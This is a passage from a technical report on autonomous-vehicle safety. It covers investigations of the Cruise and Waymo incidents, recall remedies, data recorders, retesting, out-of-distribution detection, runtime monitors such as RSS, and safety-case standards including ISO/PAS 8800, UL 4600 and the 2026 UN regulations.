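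Investigators could reconstruct the sequence because the software stored a class and a predicted path for each object. With an end-to-end steering network like DAVE-2, they would have had only a video and a list of steering angles.

### San Francisco, 2023: the mistake after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over. Cruise commissioned a root-cause analysis from the engineering firm Exponent.

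Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Later, the pedestrian fell out of the lidar's view, and the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software also misjudged the car's position and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

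According to the recall notice published by NHTSA, a Cruise car either stayed where it was after a collision or pulled over out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Engineers could improve impact detection, correct the position error, or change the rule so that the car stays still unless it has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The last repair looks the most robust because it still works when impact detection and positioning fail.

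The analysis depended on data that only Cruise held. Koopman (2024) based his study of the crash on the public version of the commissioned reports, which includes a redacted 86-page technical part. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. According to Cruise, one stated reason was that the company had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward after the impact.

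### What a recorder has to keep

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) that records events, not sensor data. It makes an entry when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or a "minimum risk" stop, detects a collision, or has a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason, and the software version must be identifiable.

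Such a record can show whether a person or the automation was driving, but not how a network reached its decision. In Tempe, it would have shown a collision and perhaps an emergency manoeuvre, but none of the changes in how the system classified the pedestrian. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone might leave no entry.

To rerun a decision, engineers need the sensor data as the network received them, the exact weights, the software around the network, the order in which messages arrived, and anything the system had stored from earlier. AutoSpies describes a Waymo car that stopped for a police officer's hand signal in May 2026, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, and drove into a collision. A recording that began after the officer disappeared would show an apparently clear junction and no visible reason for the car to wait.

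Eight cameras with two million pixels each, three bytes per pixel and 30 images a second produce 1.44 GB of data a second, or more than 5 TB an hour. Instead of storing everything, a vehicle can keep the last 30 seconds (43 GB) and save them when something triggers the recorder. But a traffic violation without an abrupt event may not trigger it. Compression saves space but changes pixel values, which could change a close decision during replay.

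An exact replay reproduces the decision and gives engineers a useful place to start experimenting, but they still have to find the cause.

### School buses: one cause repaired, more violations

Waymo's recalls provide the best public evidence on repairs to a large driverless fleet. In a recall, the company files a report with NHTSA and sends new software to its cars or restricts where they may drive, rarely bringing them into a workshop.

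Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually clear cause for a failure in which cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. An older feature made cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and drove on. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the failure came from the combination of the two.

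Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and all 3,067 cars had a correction by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

In December, The Washington Times (2025) reported that at least three more violations had occurred in Austin, Texas, after the update was complete. By late January the count was at least four, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports a total of 23 in Austin, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The August release could not have caused any Atlanta violations that happened in May.

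One later case clearly had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November software correction could have worked perfectly without preventing this. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It will have to consider why the system needed a remote assistant's answer, why the assistant was wrong, and why one wrong answer was enough to let the car pass the bus.

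Waymo may also have suspected a gap in its data. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company met the Austin school district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". The district also provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. An official counted two or three more violations after the test.

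*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the update, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). The problem therefore continued after the update, though the update may have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, while almost a year passed between the correction and the query. Most of the violations could fall in the longer period even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply.

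Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the query is not a finding, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Assuming 2,000 a week, 20 school weeks without a violation would give 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than one in 13,000 encounters. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. If only one violation in ten is caught, 20 weeks without a citation would support a limit of about one in 1,300.

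### Changing the software or limiting where it drives

Waymo's other recalls of 2026 used the word "remedy" for two very different things.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The water then swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*. Perception had therefore worked at least in part, and the error was in what the system did next. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, but this changed neither the car's perception nor its response to water. NHTSA marked the report "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended one.

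Such a restriction works only if somebody knows when to apply it. In May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the authorities issued a flash-flood advisory, and Waymo cars got stuck. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a passenger whose car got stuck three times. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November after cars got stuck on flooded streets.

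Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better procedures for dealing with closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and this time changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow down inside them. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

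The stated cause of the May failures is that the system gave the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning fault and the second is a perception fault, so they need different tests. The wording doesn't show which fault occurred in which car. Waymo may know, but the third step of the diagnosis is incomplete in the public record.

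*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. These incidents led to California's freeway ban and to Waymo's own suspension of freeway trips while it works on another remedy.

| Problem | Remedy first applied | Type of change | What happened afterwards |
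|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Update completed 17 November 2025 | Software | More violations, at least one with a different cause |
| Flooded roads | Weather and map restrictions, 20 April 2026 | Limit on driving | Cars stuck in Atlanta and San Francisco |
| Freeway construction zones | Update completed 29 June 2026, with new procedures | Software and operations | 11 incidents in closed lanes from October |
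| Closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips, November 2026 | Limit on driving | Software remedy still in development |
| Police hand signals | Update completed 6 November 2026 | Software | Too early to tell |

The freeway ban is the easiest repair in the table to confirm, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. It also provides the least information about the software. The flood restriction is similar, but it depends on forecasts and maps, so it can fail even when nothing is wrong with the car. None of the recall reports establishes whether a software change meant retraining a network, rewriting a rule or both, although this strongly affects how much retesting the change needs.

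The June software may have helped even though incidents recurred in the autumn. Waymo's recall reports give no freeway mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether incidents became rarer. The autumn incidents may also have involved different layouts of cones and signs. But the recurrences show that engineers had either tested the repair on too narrow a range of closures or misjudged the test results.

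### Why a repair needs wide retesting

Suppose a network fails on 1,000 of 100,000 recorded scenes, and a retrained version fails on 800. Retraining might have fixed 200 failures and caused no new ones, or fixed 500 and caused 300. The overall error rate is the same either way. In a 2021 study of image classifiers, Sijie Yan and colleagues called these new failures "negative flips". Retesting only the 1,000 old failures would never reveal one, because negative flips occur only in scenes the old network passed.

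Engineers therefore need a collection of past failures and another of varied situations that the previous version handled correctly. The August 2025 release shows why the second collection has to cover more than the component that changed. The release changed prediction, but the failure appeared in how the car behaved at school buses, through a feature that nobody had altered. Retesting only the changed module can therefore miss failures, even in a modular system. In an end-to-end network, the change may not have an obvious boundary at all.

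Some of the recorded failures have to be kept out of training, because a network trained on a crash may pass that crash and still fail on a similar one. Engineers should divide the recordings by incident, not by image, since images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. This can leave very few incidents for testing. If Waymo had used eight of its 12 school-bus citations for retraining and kept four for testing, passing all four would rule out only a failure rate above 53% with 95% confidence, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Simulated variations can increase the number of tests, but hundreds of variations on four incidents still reflect only four places and four buses.

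Replay is also limited because a recording shows how other road users responded to the old version. If the new version brakes two seconds earlier, the driver behind might brake too, and the cameras would film the scene from different positions. Engineers can compare the new version's first decision with the recording, but after that a simulator has to supply the reactions and the images.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison supports the claim that the car reacted quickly, but it doesn't settle whether 17 mph was an appropriate speed outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating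 the car's intended behaviour in school zones.

Releasing several changes together makes it harder to judge whether a repair worked. Waymo's November 2025 release corrected the bus fault but also included other improvements to how cars behave near stopped school buses. If violations fell afterwards, readers couldn't tell from the company's public record which change was responsible. Testing each change separately, and then all of them together, would help identify it, but every release would need more test runs.

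### Unfamiliar inputs as a clue

A vehicle can also record a score for how unusual each scene is for its networks, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method treats a network's low confidence in its output as a sign that the scene is unfamiliar. Other methods, like surprise coverage, look for neuron activity that was rare in training. After a failure, a high score suggests that the training data lacked such scenes, which helps with the fourth step. A high score can also trigger the recorder.

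Measured error rates depend heavily on the task. In 2018, Shiyu Liang and colleagues published ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, and tested it on networks that classify small photographs. In one test, with ODIN set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for plain confidence. Road scenes were much harder. In 2021, Robin Chan and colleagues published SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of photographs with unexpected objects such as animals on roads. When ODIN was set to catch 95% of the unusual pixels, it also flagged about 72% of the ordinary ones, no better than plain confidence. Later methods flag less than 10% of the ordinary pixels in the same photographs.

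Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem during driving. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of those, only about one alarm in 500 is genuine. A car that stopped at every alarm would be unusable. False alarms are less harmful in diagnosis, because engineers examine only the few seconds before a known failure. However, a high score in those seconds may still be a coincidence.

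A detector can also warn of a failure before it happens. Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2020) trained a program called SelfOracle to recognise normal camera images in a driving simulator and raise an alarm when the images became too unusual. It predicted 77% of the car's failures up to six seconds in advance. The tests used small steering networks on simulated tracks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a robotaxi in city traffic.

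The real cases suggest that unfamiliarity explains only some failures. In San Antonio, the car had detected the flood water, and the first school-bus fault came from a wrong decision about a bus the car had stopped for. A detector for unusual images might not have flagged either case. In Tempe, a simpler signal was available because the software changed its classification of the same object several times within six seconds. Engineers can search recordings for such inconsistencies without defining what a familiar scene looks like, provided that the system labels each object.

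## How is a case for safety built when the learned part cannot be fully checked?

Engineers can keep many of a neural network's mistakes from reaching the brakes or the steering by adding a runtime monitor, a simpler component that they check separately and that overrides the network when the car is about to break a safety rule. Someone then has to write a safety case, a document that explains why the network, the monitor and the tests together make the vehicle safe enough. The newest international rules for automated vehicles rely heavily on this document.

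### A simple monitor for a complex controller

The monitor works in short cycles, for example ten times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "keep the current speed".
2. The monitor calculates whether the car could still stop in time after following that command for one cycle.
3. If it could, the monitor passes the command on. If not, the monitor replaces it with full braking.

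A car that can still stop at the end of one cycle can safely start the next, so the argument holds for a trip of any length. A monitor enforces the rule during driving, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. VerSAILLE uses a similar rule, but requires engineers to prove before release that the network obeys it.

At 30 m/s, the faulty braking network from the first section brakes 56 m from an obstacle, although the car needs 62.25 m to stop. A monitor that uses the braking formula, and adds the 3 m the car travels in a tenth of a second, overrides the network as soon as it finds a gap of less than 65.25 m. Full braking therefore starts with at least 62.25 m left, and the car stops before the obstacle whatever the network has learned. Engineers have to check the monitor's few lines of code and the sensors and brakes it depends on.

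### A safe distance in numbers

The best-known rule for such a monitor is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its simplest part says how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the car's own speed and w is the speed of the car in front. Under the rule's assumptions, the car in front suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking anyone expects of it. The car behind may keep accelerating at a during its reaction time ρ before braking at b or harder.

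Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 m to stop, while the car in front stops within 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 40.4 m, or about two seconds of travel.

The required distance depends heavily on the assumed values. If the second car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance drops to 12.8 m. But if worn tyres then limit it to 5 m/s², it needs 29.4 m, and the monitor will have approved a gap of only 12.8 m. Assumptions about other drivers also matter, since 32 m is enough if the car in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s².

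IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how hard a car in front might brake. It doesn't prescribe the values, so it can't be used to decide whether 32 m or 40 m is right. RSS also has rules for sideways distance, priority and hidden pedestrians. It guarantees that a car that follows the rules will not cause a collision as long as the assumptions hold, but other road users may still cause one.

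### A verified safety net for an army vehicle

Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, applied the idea to the Polaris MRZR, an off-road vehicle that the US Army uses for research. A neural network with hidden layers of 96, 32 and 16 neurons drives it to a series of waypoints, each with a location, a heading and a speed limit. "Safe" means that the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint within a stated error. A separate planner handles obstacle avoidance, and the proof does not cover it.

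The researchers first described the vehicle by its position and velocity, but even trying to simplify the resulting formulas took hours. They switched to two points, the centres of the tightest left and right turns the vehicle could make from where it is. The vehicle has reached a waypoint when both centres are close enough to their target positions. In one of the paper's examples, the turning radius is 5 m and each centre must be within about 34 cm of its target. This allows a position error of up to about 34 cm if the heading is exact, or a heading error of up to about 4 degrees if the position is exact.

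Kopylov and colleagues then used KeYmaera X to prove two theorems: that a safe command keeps the vehicle in a safe state, and that every safe state offers at least one safe command until the vehicle arrives. Without the second theorem, the monitor might reach a state where it had to reject every command. A program called ModelPlex turned the proof into inequalities that a computer in the vehicle can check almost instantly.

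In a simple simulation, an early network reached more than 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. It did worse on the real vehicle, whose controls responded more slowly and less accurately. After the researchers retrained it with a better vehicle model, army testers reported that it followed the planned path more closely than the old controller. They also said it drove "like a student driver" and sometimes accelerated too hard.

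The safety monitor worked in the simple simulation, but the researchers say it cannot yet be applied to the real vehicle, because its proof assumes flat ground and steering that changes instantly. They retrained the network to suit the better model, but a monitor for that model would need a new proof, and the existing proof took several months of work. They doubt that their manual approach could handle friction, delays and uneven ground.

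An early version of the safe region also rejected so many of the planner's waypoints that the team had to relax it and prove the new version. The same trade-off would apply to a monitor for city traffic, since a taxi that refuses every gap can't complete its trips.

### Perception, shared failures and stopping

A monitor's rule may be three lines long, but it uses a gap measured by the perception system, which usually includes a neural network. If the controller and the monitor rely on the same neural network to process camera images, a pedestrian that the network misses will be missing from the input to both.

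Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 hazardous encounters, and the monitor fails in one of every 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in a million. But if a tenth of the controller's mistakes come from a missed object that the monitor misses too, both fail in about one encounter in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli's objection to duplicate software also applies to a controller and its monitor, so engineers can't just assume that the failures are independent.

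Engineers usually respond by giving the monitor its own sensor and a simpler task, which is to detect solid objects in the car's path without classifying them. In Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian whom the radar had already detected, a monitor that ignored classes might well have braked in time. Engineers can also look for shared causes of failure, for instance by testing both sensors in the same fog, and make the car slow down when both perform badly. These measures are a good reason to expect fewer crashes, but they don't justify multiplying the two failure rates as if the failures were independent.

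A monitor that makes a simpler check also raises more false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay braking by one second. If a monitor makes one unnecessary emergency stop every 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter will make 5,000 of them each quarter, some with another car close behind.

Stopping can also be dangerous if the car is on a level crossing, in rising flood water or in the path of an ambulance. After the collision in San Francisco, the Cruise car should have stayed still, because pulling over injured the pedestrian further. On a motorway, staying still could easily be more dangerous than pulling over.

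Engineers can give the monitor several fallbacks, such as slowing down, stopping in the lane or moving to the hard shoulder. But to use the hard shoulder, the monitor must detect that the shoulder is clear, and each added fallback requires more perception and more rules. With enough fallbacks, the monitor becomes a second planner that engineers must also check. The design therefore works best at low speed in places where stopping is nearly always acceptable.

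### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A monitor removes only part of the risk, so someone has to argue that the rest is acceptable. A safety case starts with a claim about the vehicle, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, is a worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, the standard on AI in road vehicles. It builds the safety case for a network that detects stop signs. Hawkins starts with how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and derives requirements for single camera images from this. The network must detect a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of it, and must place it within 1.2 m of its true position. He then sets requirements for the network, the data, the choice of model and the tests.

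The table applies the same steps to pedestrians. The overall claim is that, on city streets at up to 20 m/s, the detector finds people in the car's path early enough for the car to stop. The figures are illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a pedestrian in 95% of frames within 60 m leaves enough time | The car needs 44 m to stop on a wet road, so it receives 24 frames before it must brake | The misses may all concern the same people |
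| An average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions meets that requirement | A calculation that links errors in the image to errors in metres | An average can hide poor results for small or distant figures |
| The data are suitable | Checks that images match the car's camera and include children, wheelchairs and every possible combination of conditions | Nobody knows which kinds of people or scenes are missing |
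| The team chose a suitable model | A log that compares the candidates and gives reasons | Good reasons don't guarantee a good result |
| The finished network meets its requirements | Tests on images that a separate team collected, including fog in low light | Artificial fog may differ from real fog |
| The car can cope with the remaining misses | A radar monitor, lower speeds in fog and reports from the fleet | Some conditions may defeat both camera and radar |

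The weakest step is probably in the first row. A network can score 95% by detecting 19 people out of 20 in every frame and the twentieth, who might be in a wheelchair or wearing dark clothes at night, in none. The network would practically never miss a pedestrian in all 24 frames if each frame had a separate 5% chance of a miss, but the score doesn't show that the misses are separate. The requirement therefore also needs to limit how many pedestrians the network misses in all 24 frames, for example to no more than one in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to test the network on about 30,000 different people without a complete miss.

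The stop-sign case has the same gap, because it moves from missed signs to missed frames. Its limit on false detections is also loose. It appears to allow them in up to one frame in 100, or about one every three seconds at 30 frames a second. The software that tracks objects from frame to frame has to filter these out, so the case for the detector depends on another component.

Complete data coverage is difficult even for road signs. Hawkins's data requirements list six conditions, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each. These allow 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class, so an average class can't include all the combinations unless about 30% of them are impossible. Real photographs will also repeat the common combinations many times. The team in the example fills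 gaps with artificial rain, fog and glare. It also has to remove signs that Britain doesn't use, because the photographs come from Germany and the car is for British roads.

In the example, one verification target is that the network should spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence is that the network keeps its required precision up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins doesn't report how well humans do at that setting or what visibility in metres it corresponds to, so the evidence doesn't yet show that the network meets the target. He says test results may lead engineers to change the requirements, for instance by allowing the car to drive only up to a certain level of fog.

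A safety case written out like this can be useful even when it fails to convince, because each of these objections concerns a particular step. An engineer can respond with a new requirement, a further test or a limit on where the car drives.

### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 and AMLAS are the main alternatives to ISO/PAS 8800 for building such a case. UL 4600, drafted under Philip Koopman's lead and first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, covers the whole automated vehicle. It lists topics the safety case must address and common mistakes it must rule out. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS in 2021 as a method for a single learned component. It gives a standard form of argument for each of six stages, from defining the component's role to installing it in the larger system.

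ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and AMLAS do not set a numerical minimum for coverage. ISO/PAS 8800 requires test cases that "adequately verify" the safety requirements within the stated range of inputs. Engineers have to choose these test cases with established methods, such as testing at boundary values and using experience to guess where errors are likely. UL 4600 expects developers to argue that they have covered the ODD and its hazards well enough. AMLAS asks for data that meet the four criteria in the stop-sign case (relevant, complete, accurate and balanced), but completeness is still judged against a list that people have written.

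They require even less on legibility. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for evidence of "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", which would include a rule about orange shirts, but none of the requirements Hawkins quotes obliges anyone to understand the network. AMLAS concentrates on performance and robustness, and its development log explains why the engineers made their choices but not how the network reaches its outputs. UL 4600 doesn't require a readable model either. A developer can therefore comply with all three without knowing what rule the network follows. This is realistic, because a strict legibility requirement would currently exclude every large camera network.

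The documents are easiest to use together. UL 4600 helps a reviewer notice what a safety case leaves out, AMLAS helps engineers write the section on the neural network, and ISO/PAS 8800 connects that section to the rest of a car maker's safety process.

### Estimating performance by situation

A single estimate for the whole detector would be weak evidence in the pedestrian case, because it could hide the conditions in which the network fails. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a separate estimate for each situation, such as "rain at night". The data could come from "shadow mode", in which a network runs in a vehicle without controlling it.

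For a situation with r successes in n trials, the estimate and its uncertainty are

E = (r + 1)/(n + 2) and u = 2/(n + 2).

With no data, E is one half and u is 1, meaning complete uncertainty. As data accumulate, E approaches the observed success rate and u approaches zero. If the system can't identify which of two situations it is in, it divides each observation between them in proportion to their probabilities. An observation that is 80% likely to come from rain adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for the other situation.

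Herd and colleagues trained an object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of American driving images, and counted how many of the labelled people it found. The 95% intervals below come from the probability distribution the method uses.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
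| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 10–44% |

The overall figure is very precise, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about performance in fog. The paper says that performance in fog at dawn or dusk "appears adequate" but that the data are scarce. Performance there seems worse than adequate, because even the upper end of the interval is far below the overall rate. However, several of the 22 people may have been in the same photograph, which would make the interval too narrow. Either way, an engineer has a clear reason to keep the car out of such fog until there are more data.

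These percentages are not rates of dangerous failures, because Herd and colleagues count every labelled person equally, including those who are far away or mostly hidden. They also used labels to identify the people the detector missed, whereas a vehicle in shadow mode would need another way to do this. Each new condition also multiplies the number of situations, and many soon have almost no data. For lorries in fog at night, the only observation was a miss, and the resulting estimate of 33% mostly reflects the starting assumption of one half.

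The method can cover only the situations on the list, and it assumes that performance within each one stays the same. Unlike an overall average, it lets a reviewer see which parts of the safety case rest on 4,000 observations and which rest on 22.

### The United Nations regulations of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted its first general rules for automated driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum passed identical rules in two votes, one for each of two international agreements. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China, which do not belong to the 1958 agreement.

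Four duties for the manufacturer appear in the summary of the GTR in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks.
- It tests the vehicle in three ways: in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- It writes a safety case to show that the ADS can safely perform the whole driving task.
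- It monitors the vehicles after launch and reports what happens.

The vehicle must also carry a data recorder. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the January draft, which sets the standard of safety as that of a "competent and careful human driver". This phrase is open to interpretation, and a British proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it applies it. A manufacturer could use a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour.

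The rules give no single pass mark. In March, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted them, said the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The draft guidance that accompanies the rules addresses coverage. In a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission says that assessors can judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, but that none of these is reliable alone. In another proposal, the Commission asks manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they used to test the car's fallback response, but drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This approach is close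 to PRISSMA's and does not specify how much coverage is enough. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The UN rules seem to give learned components no special treatment. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement by the European association of car-parts suppliers, calls them "strictly technology-neutral", so the same requirements apply to an end-to-end network as to conventional code. This avoids tying the law to today's designs, but it leaves each manufacturer and assessor to decide what evidence about training data or retraining is enough.

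GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group also lists remote assistance among the subjects the first version doesn't address. This omission is serious because a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin.

UN Regulation No. 185 will take effect on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. The formal notice (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. Published accounts give different dates for the rules. UN News (2026) reported in June that they would take effect in roughly one month, CLEPA expected late 2026 or early 2027, and a UN official quoted by CTV News said January 2027. The one-month figure may have come from confusion with the notice, which followed the vote by about five weeks.

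### How far the main markets follow

The European Union belongs to the 1958 agreement and can approve vehicles under Regulation 185 once that regulation is in force. It also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, and an amendment to them adds separate specifications for automated valet parking. Manufacturers will therefore deal with two related sets of rules for some time.

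Britain belongs to the same agreement. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers, nearly the UN's wording. The Act still needs detailed regulations, and as of 2025, the government planned to complete the system in the second half of 2027.

The United States voted for the GTR, so the 1998 agreement obliges it to start its own rule-making process, but not to adopt the GTR as law. At a meeting in January, the American representative said her country intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before sale, so a compulsory safety case would be a considerable change.

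China voted for the draft GTR, but its representative told the same meeting that a national regulation would build on it and add more detailed provisions. A vehicle that meets the UN rules could therefore still fail to qualify in China.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, welcomed the rules. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, advocacy director Stefano Ammirati called them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology. His description is fair, since the guidance for the rules is still in draft.

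### When the conclusion comes first

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the vehicle. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people whose task is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence against it. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. An automated fleet with a long record of uneventful miles could encourage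 the same assumption.

Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can correct for this. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, and in Hawkins's example people outside the development team create the test data. The UN rules also provide for confirmatory tests, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's claims. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

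The value of a review depends on the reviewer's access and effort. Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case for approving work it had not properly checked. Under the draft UN guidance, assessors may use the manufacturer's own description and safety claims to help choose their scenarios. That makes sense for checking a claim, but it could lead them to overlook the same situations as the manufacturer. They also need scenarios from other sources, such as other companies' accidents.

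A developer can also state in advance what would prove the case wrong. UL 4600 does this with "safety performance indicators", which measure whether a claim still holds in use. For the pedestrian detector, the team could count how often the radar monitor brakes for a person whom the camera network missed in all 24 frames. If the claim is that this happens to no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, a fleet that passes 100,000 pedestrians should record about ten such cases at most, and thirty would refute the claim. The count would exclude people whom both the camera and the radar missed, so the fleet also needs to record collisions and near misses that neither sensor predicted.
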